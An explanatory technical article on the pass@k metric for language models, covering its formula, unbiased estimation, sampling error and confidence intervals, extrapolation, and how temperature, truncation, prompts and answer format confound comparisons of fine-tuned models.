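# Pass@k as a measure of generation diversity and quality: computing it, reading it, and judging what a gain shows about a fine-tuned model

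## What pass@k measures and why it is used to judge fine-tuning

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independently sampled answers from a language model is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Researchers use it on tasks where a program can check the answer, mainly programming and mathematics. With k = 1, it is the ordinary success rate of a single answer. With k = 100, a problem counts as solved if any of the 100 answers is correct. Researchers often compare a model's curve of pass@k against k before and after further training to judge what the training did. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) calls pass@k the field's default protocol for deciding whether reinforcement learning improved a model.

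### Why one model gives many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and the text so far. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Yu, 2025, *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*). A model with fixed weights therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a problem, and two answers sampled from it can easily differ, with one right and the other wrong.

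Temperature changes these probabilities before each token is drawn. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one, so repeated sampling mostly returns the same answer. A high temperature raises the chance of drawing unlikely tokens. The best setting depends on k. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that for one of their models a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. They attributed the difference to more varied samples at the higher temperature, which help when only one of many attempts has to work. A pass@k figure therefore describes a model at particular sampling settings.

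A program called the checker (many papers call it a verifier) then marks each answer as either correct or incorrect. For code, it usually uses unit tests, which run the code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. For mathematics, it usually extracts the final result and compares it with the known one. The checker that Rath and colleagues used strips formatting and compares numbers as exact fractions, so that 0.5 and 1/2 match. A checker that compares only final results will pass a faulty argument that reaches the right number.

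### From one answer to k answers

Take a single problem and fix the sampling settings. The success probability, p, is the chance that one sampled answer to that problem is correct. One answer fails with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a problem with p = 0.1, this gives 0.10 at k = 1, 0.65 at k = 10 and 0.99997 at k = 100. The increase comes entirely from giving the same model more attempts.

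Pass@k for a set of problems is the average of these values. Chen and colleagues printed three programming problems that their model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, for which the formula gives the following values.

| Success probability p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average (pass@k) | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

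The easy problem stops adding to the curve after a few attempts, and most of the rise between k = 10 and k = 100 comes from the hardest one. The formula has to be applied to each problem before averaging. Averaging the three success probabilities first and putting the result, 0.36, into the formula would give 0.99 at k = 10, far above the true 0.63. In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate the curve from a finite number of sampled answers per problem.

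### Where the measure came from

The idea of scoring a system on whether any of several attempts works came from program synthesis. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary language, into C++. Earlier work had mostly scored such translations by textual similarity to a reference program. Kulal and colleagues instead ran the programs on test cases and reported the "success rate at B", the share of tasks for which the system found an accepted program within B trials. With 100 trials, this rate rose from about 25% to 44.7%. The trials were not independent samples, because the system searched through candidate programs in order of decreasing probability and so never tried the same one twice.

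Chen and colleagues credit that work with the measure and gave pass@k its present form, which uses independent samples from a language model. Their model, Codex, was a version of GPT fine-tuned on public code. They tested it on HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. They argued for running the code because a function can be written correctly in many ways, and comparing it with one reference text misses most of them. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

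In the same year, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) applied the measure to mathematics under the name test@N, the percentage of problems solved at least once in N guesses. By 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues were applying pass@k to any task with an automatic check, including questions about images, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

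### Two ways of fine-tuning a model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower kind of task. It changes the probabilities of the model's answers, and therefore its chance of solving each problem. The natural comparison is with the starting model, which is the model just before the fine-tuning under study.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers by adjusting its weights so that each token of an example becomes more probable after the tokens that precede it. Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on correct standalone functions, and the resulting model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem, up from 28.8%. The examples can also come from the model itself. In one arm of their experiment, Rath and colleagues drew eight answers per problem from the model, kept the shortest one that the checker accepted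 and trained on that. In both cases, the training raises the probability of a particular text. It does not reward correct answers that use a different method, and their probability can fall because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own answers instead of on examples. The model samples answers, a checker marks them, and training makes the accepted ones more probable and the rejected ones less so. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open models. The RLVR stage used roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following. A correct answer earned a reward of 10 and any other answer 0, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the smaller model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the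 larger model's stayed at 93.5%.

RLVR rewards any correct answer, however the model reaches it, but only if the model samples it. Yu calculates that if a class of correct answers has a total probability below ε, then k samples contain one of them with a probability of at most about kε. If ε is one in a thousand and the model samples eight answers per problem, this probability is less than 1%. Training then reinforces the solutions the model already finds, and the rare ones may never get a reward. This is one reason researchers want to know more about a fine-tuned model than its pass@1.

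### A success rate and a diagnostic

People use pass@k for two quite different purposes, and the same number can be excellent for one and beside the point for the other.

In practical use, pass@k is the success rate of a system that generates k attempts, runs a checker on each and delivers one that passes. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) splits the performance of such a system into coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct, and precision, the ability to pick out the correct answer. When unit tests or a proof checker can identify the correct answers, more coverage means more solved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. Five attempts per issue with that model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total,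 while a single attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. Those models are long out of date, but making more attempts with a cheaper model is still an option.

All this depends on having the checker when the model is used. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle who knows the unit tests. They note that an autocomplete tool has no such tests and has to show its user one suggestion. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026), Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects that the measure is "exponentially forgiving". Brooker's example is a twenty-sided die that has to show one particular face. Each throw succeeds 5% of the time, but pass@100 is 99.4%. Brooker accepts pass@k for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a similar distinction, using pass@k for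 tools where one success is enough and a stricter measure, pass^k, for products that have to work every time. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds in 75% of single attempts succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time.

Pass@k is useful as a diagnostic even if nobody intends to sample 256 answers per question, because a large k can reveal what a model is able to produce but seldom does. Yue and colleagues say they use it to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure practical usefulness. They count a problem as within a model's potential scope if any of the k samples solves it, and by this test they found that starting models overtook their RLVR-trained versions at large k. Yu similarly interprets a low pass@1 with a high pass@k to mean that correct answers are within the model's distribution but have little probability.

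Pass@k was used to diagnose the effects of fine-tuning soon after it was named. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* follows a model through 100 epochs of fine-tuning. Test@1 improved almost throughout, while test@100 peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. The researchers needed varied attempts from this model to train a second model to judge them, so they stopped after two epochs, though test@1 alone would have favored training longer. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* finds the same pattern in later models, where pass@k falls during SFT as pass@1 improves. It attributes the fall to probability converging on a single line of reasoning and a single final answer.

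Many papers go on to treat pass@k as a measure of diversity. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) describes pass@1 as measuring single-attempt accuracy and pass@k as emphasizing "the model's ability to generate diverse correct solutions". Rath and colleagues, who dispute this reading, say that the field mostly adopts it implicitly, by using pass@1 to represent capability and pass@k at larger k to check whether the model lost variety in gaining that capability.

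### The claim: pass@1 flat, pass@32 up

When pass@32 rises after fine-tuning but pass@1 stays about the same, a typical claim is that the model's likely answers have become more diverse.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026) report a real example in *Influence-Directed Distillation*. They studied a form of training in which a small model writes answers and a stronger one supplies the training signal for each token. Their variant weakens the updates that would further concentrate the small model's probabilities. On problems from a February 2025 mathematics competition, the standard method and the variant had almost the same pass@1, 26.5% and 26.3%, but pass@16 was 51.7% for the standard method and 60.0% for the variant. Yang and colleagues describe gains of this kind as a recovery of diversity, and they also support this by measuring how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were. Pass@1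 was flat only relative to the standard method. The starting model had scored 23.1% on pass@1 and 39.0% on pass@16, so both had risen. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) contains a similar inference, from better pass@k to "a broader range of plausible reasoning paths".

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), three rounds of self-training raised a small model's pass@1 on one test set from 31.0% to 44.1%, but raised pass@32 only from 78.0% to 78.8%. The paper's interpretation is that training mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach by sampling.

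A gain at large k can be taken to show three different things, each of which needs different evidence. One is that the model's answers have become more diverse, meaning that they differ more from one another. The formula for pass@k contains only p and k, so it does not measure these differences directly. Another is that the fine-tuned model can solve problems that the starting model cannot, or cannot within a realistic number of attempts. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to test for such newly solvable problems.

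Better single answers are the most useful of the three in practice but have the least support in the data, because pass@1 in these cases has not risen and may have dropped. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that raises pass@100 on three coding benchmarks and lowers pass@1 on all of them. The paper defends the method by arguing that reinforcement learning is known to turn pass@k into pass@1. The better single answers are therefore a prediction about what a further round of training would produce.

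## Computing a pass@k curve from a finite set of samples

The simplest way to estimate pass@100 is to draw 100 answers per problem and record whether any of them is correct. This estimate is right on average, but each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1, so the total can vary a good deal between runs. To reduce this variation, Chen and colleagues draw more than k answers per problem and use all of them.

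### The estimator

For each problem, draw n answers independently under fixed sampling settings and let c be the number that the checker accepts. Then compute, for every k up to n,

estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The average of these values over all problems is the estimate of pass@k for the benchmark. A single set of n answers yields the whole curve. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 for k up to 100. A more recent paper, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), uses 20 answers per problem for checks during training and 128 for its deeper evaluations.

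Suppose that 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and 56 of these sets contain only wrong answers. The other 196, or 77.8%, contain at least one correct answer. The formula computes this share, so the pass@5 estimate is 0.778.

The estimator is also unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the experiment its estimates would average to the true value. Any five of the ten answers are five independent draws from the model, so they include a correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5. The fraction of the 252 subsets that contain a correct answer therefore has this same expected value. The overlap between subsets affects only the variance. The algebraic proof by Chen and colleagues starts from the binomial distribution of c and uses the identity C(n, c) × C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, c). Summing over c then shows that the expected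 value of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is (1 − p)^k, the chance that k answers all fail.

Computing the two binomial coefficients separately is a bad idea, because they get very large (C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58) and the division becomes numerically unstable. Cancelling common terms first gives

estimate = 1 − (n − c)/n × (n − c − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next answer drawn is wrong, given that all the earlier ones were wrong and were not put back. In the example, 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 0.222, so the estimate is again 1 − 0.222 = 0.778. Going from k to k + 1 multiplies the product by (n − c − k)/(n − k), a ratio that Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) derive in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. A short loop can therefore compute the whole curve. Once a factor reaches zero, the estimate is 1 for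 every larger k.

### Why the plug-in formula reads too low

A simpler estimate puts the observed share c/n into the original formula in place of p. For 2 correct answers out of 10, this plug-in formula gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672, which is the pass@5 of a problem with p = 0.2. That does not make 0.672 more trustworthy than 0.778, because the evaluator knows only that two of ten answers were correct, not that p is 0.2. A fair test fixes p at 0.2 and compares what the two formulas give over all the counts that could turn up.

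| Correct answers out of 10 | Probability of this count | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.672 | 0.594 |

The plug-in formula falls 8 points short on average. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so a count of correct answers that is too low by chance lowers the estimate more than a count that is too high by the same amount raises it. Chen and colleagues explain the shortfall by noting that the plug-in formula is equivalent to drawing k answers from the pool of n with replacement. The same wrong answer can then be drawn twice, so five such draws are less likely on average to include a correct answer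 than five new samples.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" plots the plug-in and unbiased estimators against n and finds that the plug-in formula consistently underestimates pass@k, with a gap that does not fully close even at n > 5k. For a hard problem with p = 0.01 and k = 100, the true value is 0.634, but the plug-in formula still averages about 0.598 at n = 500. Because the gap shrinks as n grows, a model can seem better just because it was sampled more often. This makes the plug-in formula unfair for comparing a starting model with 100 answers per problem to a fine-tuned one with 200.

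The unbiased estimator has slightly higher variance than the plug-in formula at small n. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with partial solutions in the prompt, reverses this comparison. It presents the plug-in formula as the direct calculation and rejects it for excessive variance, but the formula's problem is bias.

### What counts as one sample

The n samples in the estimator must be separate attempts at the whole problem. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe an implementation that instead used the number of unit tests as n and the number a single program passed as c. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, although both pass 40% of their tests and neither solves its problem. Because each program is a single attempt, each problem has n = 1 and c = 0, so pass@5 cannot be estimated.

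In simulated data with ten tasks, three agents and eight attempts per task, the faulty version gave scores between 0.959 and 0.975, while the correct one gave 0.000, 0.000 and 0.125. Jiang and colleagues call the correct figure reliability@k, though it is ordinary pass@k. They write that current benchmark implementations make this mistake, but the faulty code they show is from their own framework, CodeBench, and they did not survey others. Their simulation therefore shows how large the error can be, but not how common it is. A surprisingly high pass@k is still a reason to check what value of n was used.

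Attempts must also not affect one another. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that pass@k makes sense for code because a failed program does not change the problem for the next attempt. An agent that edits files or sends messages may well change it, unless the evaluator resets the environment. Kazdan and colleagues likewise exclude methods in which later attempts use feedback from earlier ones, such as code repair guided by error messages.

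### Sampling error on a single problem

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one run, and the error depends heavily on how close k is to n. For a problem with exactly one correct answer among 128 samples, the estimator reduces to k/n, which gives 0.8% at k = 1, 50% at k = 64 and 100% at k = 128. If that one answer had been wrong, the estimate would have been zero at all three values of k.

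Kazdan and colleagues derive the variance of the estimate at k = 1 and k = n. At k = 1 it is p(1 − p)/n, which falls as n grows. At k = n it is (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n), because the estimate is 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For p = 0.01 and n = k = 100, the estimate is 0 in 37% of runs and 1 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.48. Drawing 400 answers and keeping k = 100 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.20.

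This is why the common advice is to draw well over k samples per problem, where k is the largest value of interest. *QuestA* uses an n of at least 2k, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, considers 2k to 4k stable enough after bounding the worst-case error. For a benchmark of 30 problems and a large k, the worst-case 95% margin of error is about ±18 points at n = k, ±12 at n = 2k and ±8 at n = 4k. Real margins are smaller because only some problems have the success probability that makes the noise largest. Even so, n = 4k is not excessive when the gain being measured is five points.

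The estimator gives a problem with c = 0 a score of zero at every k, but p may be small and positive. If all n answers fail, values of p up to roughly 3/n are compatible with the data at the 95% level. For n = 128 the limit is 2.3%, and a problem with p = 2.3% has a true pass@128 of 95%. So failing all 128 samples is weak evidence about what would happen in another 128. These zeros don't bias the average over many problems, because they offset the problems on which one lucky answer pushed the estimate too high. But they are misleading when used to label individual problems as solvable or unsolvable.

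A pass@k curve can be smooth even when its estimates are imprecise, because all its points are computed from the same counts. Kazdan and colleagues prove that for a problem with some correct and some wrong answers, the estimate at any one k determines the estimate at every other k. If a fine-tuned model is ahead at k = 32, 64 and 128, the same two lucky answers may account for its lead at all three points, so the three leads are not independent evidence that it is better.

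### A small benchmark stays small

Sampling more answers removes only one of two kinds of error. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of a benchmark average over M problems into

(τ² + average σ²) / M,

where σ² is the sampling variance of the estimate for one problem and τ² is the variance of the true values between problems. They write this out for the average success rate, and the same split holds for pass@k. Increasing n shrinks σ² and leaves τ² as it was.

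If the true pass@k values have a standard deviation of 0.4 across problems, then 30 problems give a 95% interval about 28 points wide (±14), even with unlimited samples per problem. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) reports similar intervals, 25 to 30 points wide at k = 60, for 20 models on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, with five trials per problem.

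Whether the τ² term belongs in the interval depends on the claim. A researcher who cares only about these 30 problems can leave it out and make the result as precise as they like by drawing more samples. A claim that fine-tuning improved a model's mathematics also covers problems outside the benchmark, so τ² has to stay in. Milletarì and Kundu add that the calculation treats the problems as independent draws from a wider population, which the benchmark's makers may not have ensured. They also note that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative selection of problems. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* warns that intervals can also be much too narrow when tasks are related.

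The simplest way to get an interval is to divide the standard deviation of the per-problem estimates by the square root of M. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does this for its pass@k curves. The result reflects variation both across problems and across repeated answers, because each per-problem estimate carries its own sampling noise, though the paper describes it as reflecting only variation across problems.

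### Intervals on a difference between two models

Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ reliably. Most of the spread between problems comes from difficulty that both models face, and it cancels if the evaluator runs both models on the same problems and takes the difference in their results on each one. Suppose the per-problem values have a standard deviation of 0.4 for each model and a correlation of 0.9 between models. With 30 problems, the margin on the difference between the two averages is ±20 points if they are treated as unrelated, but ±6 points if the results are paired by problem.

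The bootstrap does this without any formula for the variance:

1. Draw M problems at random from the benchmark, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each problem drawn, take the pass@k estimates of both models and subtract.
3. Average the differences and store the result.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the stored values is the interval.

Pooling the answers to all problems and resampling them individually would be wrong, because we can't learn how difficult one problem is from 128 answers to another.

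Pairing also changes where the remaining noise comes from. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared all pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of question-level results, and found that in paired comparisons, generating different answers typically added more noise than the choice of questions. More samples per problem are therefore of limited use for estimating one model's score precisely on a small benchmark, but they can help a lot when comparing two models.

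Fine-tuning with the same method but a different random seed produces a different model, and drawing more samples from one finished model doesn't reveal this variation. A claim about the method, rather than about one set of weights, therefore needs several training runs. Rath and colleagues trained each main variant three times. For one comparison, they resampled 100 problems, kept the results of all three runs for every problem drawn, and averaged them. An interval computed this way accounts for variation in the choice of problems but not for variation between training runs. Elsewhere, they pooled the runs with a random-effects model, which adds the variance between seeds. Three runs are few for estimating that variance, so reporting the difference for each seed is also useful.

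The same caution applies to single problems. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) computes, for each problem, the probability that p is higher for one model than for another, starting from a uniform prior (all values of p equally plausible beforehand). Suppose a starting model solves a problem in 0 of 128 samples and its fine-tuned version solves it in 1 of 128. The estimated pass@128 for the problem rises from 0 to 1, but by this calculation the probability that p rose is only about 75%.

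### When a missing difference means too little data

Studies often find that two models differ at k = 1 but no longer differ significantly at large k. The test may have become too weak to detect a remaining difference, so this result does not by itself show that the models have converged.

At large k, most problems contribute little to the difference between two models. Problems with a high p score near 1 for both models, and those with p far below 1/k score near 0 for both. The difference comes mainly from the few problems in between, where the estimates are also noisiest. On a benchmark of 30 problems, each counts for 3.3 points, so an eight-point gain like the one Yang and colleagues reported at k = 16 would amount to about two and a half problems.

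Rath and colleagues used simulation to estimate the smallest difference their design could detect with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). It was about 2 points at pass@1 and 2 to 3 points at pass@8 and pass@32. The gaps they observed at the larger k were between 0.5 and 2 points, and every interval included zero. Such a result is compatible with no difference or with a real difference of a point or two. An honest report of it includes the interval, since an interval from −1 to +1 means the models are close for most purposes, while one from −8 to +10 gives almost no information about how they compare.

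### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose ranking models by a posterior estimate of the success probability instead of pass@k. With right-or-wrong answers and a uniform prior, the estimate for a problem with c correct answers out of n is (c + 1)/(n + 2). The model's score is the average of these estimates over all problems, and an exact formula gives its uncertainty without a bootstrap. Two models count as different only if the gap between their scores is large relative to their combined uncertainty.

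On two mathematics competitions, the ranking of 11 models settled into its final order after an average of about 44 and 27 trials with the Bayesian score, compared with about 70 and 49 with the best pass@k variants. In a simulation, two models with true averages of 0.608 and 0.621 on 30 questions needed about 199 trials per question before their order was 95% certain, so a handful of runs is too few to reliably rank models this close.

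The comparison with pass@k favors Hariri and colleagues' score, because the "final order" was the ranking by average accuracy over 80 trials, which is pass@1. They prove that with a uniform prior their score always ranks models exactly as average accuracy does, so it had to do well on this test. Pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 measure something else and may rank models differently without being wrong. The method is a good way to put an interval on pass@1, but it does not replace a pass@k curve for someone asking what happens at large k. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

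One could extend the Bayesian approach to large k by averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the posterior for p, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. For a problem with 0 correct answers out of 128, a uniform prior gives an estimated pass@128 of 50% and an estimated pass@1000 of 89%. These estimates are high because a p of 0.5 is as plausible as one of 0.001 under a uniform prior, and a better prior has to come from data.

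### Extrapolating beyond n

The unbiased estimator works only up to k = n. Estimating pass@k for larger k requires a model of how the success probability p varies across problems. Kazdan and colleagues assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, and choose the α and β that make the benchmark's observed counts c most likely. Pass@k for any k is then the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution, which equals 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function.

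The more usual method fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k, then extends the line to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points on the line are not independent, that their variances differ, and that the curve may not follow a power law at all, or may do so only at values of k beyond the data. They tested the methods on programming, mathematics and attempts to break models' safety training, using 10,000 recorded samples per problem as ground truth. The straight-line method often predicted pass rates above 1, while the beta fit was the most accurate across models and datasets.

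They also change how they allocate samples among problems. Easy problems hardly affect pass@k at large k, so they give each new sample to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. In a simulation with 64 problems, 256 samples in total and k = 1,000, this cut the mean squared error from 0.000017 to 0.000006. On their real data, they found it hard to isolate the benefit of this step.

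Tironi and colleagues extended the approach to mixtures of up to four beta distributions and added confidence intervals. They tested it on pass^k and on the average of pass@1 to pass@k. With five trials per problem and k = 60, the mixture's average error on 3,600 graduate-level science questions was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 for the plug-in formula. On two collections of competition mathematics with only 30 to 53 problems per set, the mixture's average errors were 4.8 and 6.6 points. When n was at least k, the direct combinatorial estimators were more accurate than the mixture. They recommend using the direct estimator up to k = n, and the mixture for larger k and for confidence intervals.

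Extrapolation is a weak basis for judging a fine-tuned model at large k, because pass@k there depends on how many problems have a p just above zero and how many have a p of exactly zero, and these cannot be told apart with a small sample. Kazdan and colleagues illustrate this with a benchmark in which half the problems have p = 0.3 and the rest are impossible. True pass@k levels off at 50%, but with too few samples on the impossible half, their fit predicts a higher value. Even with unlimited samples, the fitted curve is only as accurate as a beta distribution's match to the benchmark. If two extrapolated curves cross at k = 1,000 but nobody drew more than 100 answers per problem, the crossing is a prediction of the fitted distributions, and testing it requires drawing the additional answers.

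## Making two models' curves comparable

A pass@k curve depends on the sampling settings, prompt, length limit, checker and problems as well as the model. A difference in any of these can hide a gain at large k, or create one even if fine-tuning taught the model nothing new. Drawing more samples makes the curves more precise, but it does not explain why they differ.

### Temperature and truncation

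Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for their model rises with k, so no single temperature gives the best pass@k at every k. The same temperature can also affect two models differently, because sampling divides a model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If fine-tuning only doubled every score, the fine-tuned model at temperature 1.2 would be identical to the starting model at 0.6, but the two would have different curves if both were sampled at 0.6.

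Most evaluations also use top-p truncation, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. Temperature can make unlikely tokens rarer or more common, but any setting above zero leaves them possible. Truncation rules them out, so a solution that has to start with a discarded token will never be sampled, however large k is. Truncation also restricts a more confident model more. With a top-p of 0.7, a model that gives its most likely token a probability of 0.65 still has at least two tokens to choose from. If fine-tuning raises that probability to 0.75, only one is left.

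Temperature can change pass@k at large k while barely changing pass@1. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew 1,024 answers per problem at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one answer at zero. Average accuracy was nearly the same across temperatures, but the differences in pass@k widened as k grew. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% at temperature 0.6 and 73.3% with all the temperatures pooled.

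The pooled figure uses about twelve times as many samples, so Wu and colleagues also drew 13,312 answers at a single temperature. This produced some more correct answers, but a GPT-5 judge attributed them to guessing. Some of the apparent differences between temperatures may still be noise. For example, one problem had 2 correct answers out of 1,024 at a temperature of 0.7 and none at 0.9. If the true success probability was 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, the 1,024 answers at 0.9 would include no correct ones about 14% of the time. Even so, changing the temperature can raise pass@k while pass@1 stays flat, without any training.

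### Three ways to choose the settings

The simplest protocol gives both models the same settings. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95, a limit of 16,384 tokens and the same prompt. This shows the effect of swapping in the new weights alone. It is easy to reproduce and leaves little room for tuning, but the shared settings may suit one model better. In their temperature sweep, the starting model got worse above 1.0 as its text became less coherent, while the RLVR-trained model stayed fairly stable, so a shared temperature of 1.2 would have favored the trained model. They chose 0.6 because both models did well there.

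Another option is to use each model's best sampling settings at each k. This compares what the models can achieve when someone tunes the sampling for a given number of attempts, which is usually what matters to a person choosing between them. Chen and colleagues did something similar for the models they compared with Codex, taking the best result from three temperatures for one model and from two for another.

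The best of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If five temperatures are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest estimate will be about 2.3 points too high on average. The evaluator should therefore try the same candidate settings for both models and choose among them on problems not used in the final comparison. Differences between settings can be as large as the gains under study. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, sampled one RLVR-trained model at three temperatures and got pass@256 scores of 58.25%, 61.40% and 59.10% on 120 competition problems.

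The third protocol matches the models on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. RLVR usually lowers entropy, so the evaluator raises the trained model's temperature until its average entropy equals the starting model's. This tests whether a difference at large k comes from the overall amount of randomness.

Yue and colleagues ran this test because their trained models fell behind the starting models at large k. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, raising the trained model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased its entropy from 0.22 to 0.47, about the starting model's level. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Yue and colleagues conclude that lower entropy explains part of the loss at large k but not all of it. However, two models with the same average entropy may still vary in different ways, one in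 its choice of method and the other in how it words a sentence.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained the Guru models on six kinds of reasoning task. Raising the temperature or top-p improved pass@k at large k and offset some of the narrowing that came with training. Because pass@k is sensitive to these settings, they advise treating it as "an informative but not exhaustive indicator" of what a model can solve.

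For a claimed gain at large k, the most useful extra experiment is to run the starting model at several temperatures. If one of them gives the same pass@32 as the fine-tuned model with no loss at pass@1, changing the temperature alone would have produced the same gain. Comparing the two models only at the same settings can't rule this out.

### Prompt and answer format

Many math checkers look for the final answer inside a "box" formatting command, which the prompt often asks the model to use. A model that learns to use this command can score higher without giving better answers.

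Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of a reported gain was a change of answer format by scoring the same stored outputs with two programs. One was an answer extractor copied from public code, and the other also accepted answers stated in ordinary text, such as "the answer is B". On 500 multiple-choice science questions, the gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 points with an extractor that read only boxed answers and 9.8 points with the more flexible one. Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside the training domain, 82% of the reported gain was a change of format. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses instead.

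How much of a gain comes from format depends on the models and the task. For a 32B pair, almost none of it did. On free-form mathematics, both the starting and the trained models boxed nearly all their answers, so there was little formatting to correct. Lyu also measured single answers, not pass@k.

At large k, a format problem has little effect on scores for easy questions but still lowers them on hard ones. Suppose a model puts only 30% of its correct answers in the box. On an easy question with p = 0.5, the measured pass@1 drops from 0.50 to 0.15, but pass@32 is still above 0.99. On a hard question with p = 0.01, pass@32 drops from 0.28 to 0.09. Since hard questions account for most of the differences at large k, learning to use the box can raise pass@k at large k too.

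The prompt can also make the starting model perform worse. Yue and colleagues used the prompts from RLVR training for both models and gave the starting models no worked examples. The starting models often produced badly formatted or meaningless text, though with enough samples they also produced correct, well-formatted answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the Qwen2.5-Math starting models answered well without any prompt template. Applying a template damaged this ability, and part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from restoring it.

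In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B with a template that suppresses its usual reasoning by inserting an empty thinking block. Forty steps of reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by 26.4 points. They then shifted the original weights, without any reward training, along a single direction computed from the original model's own unlabeled outputs. This raised accuracy by 13.8 points and made the answers about four times as long. They used a trained checkpoint only to set the size of the shift. So about half of the gain was available from a habit the model already had.

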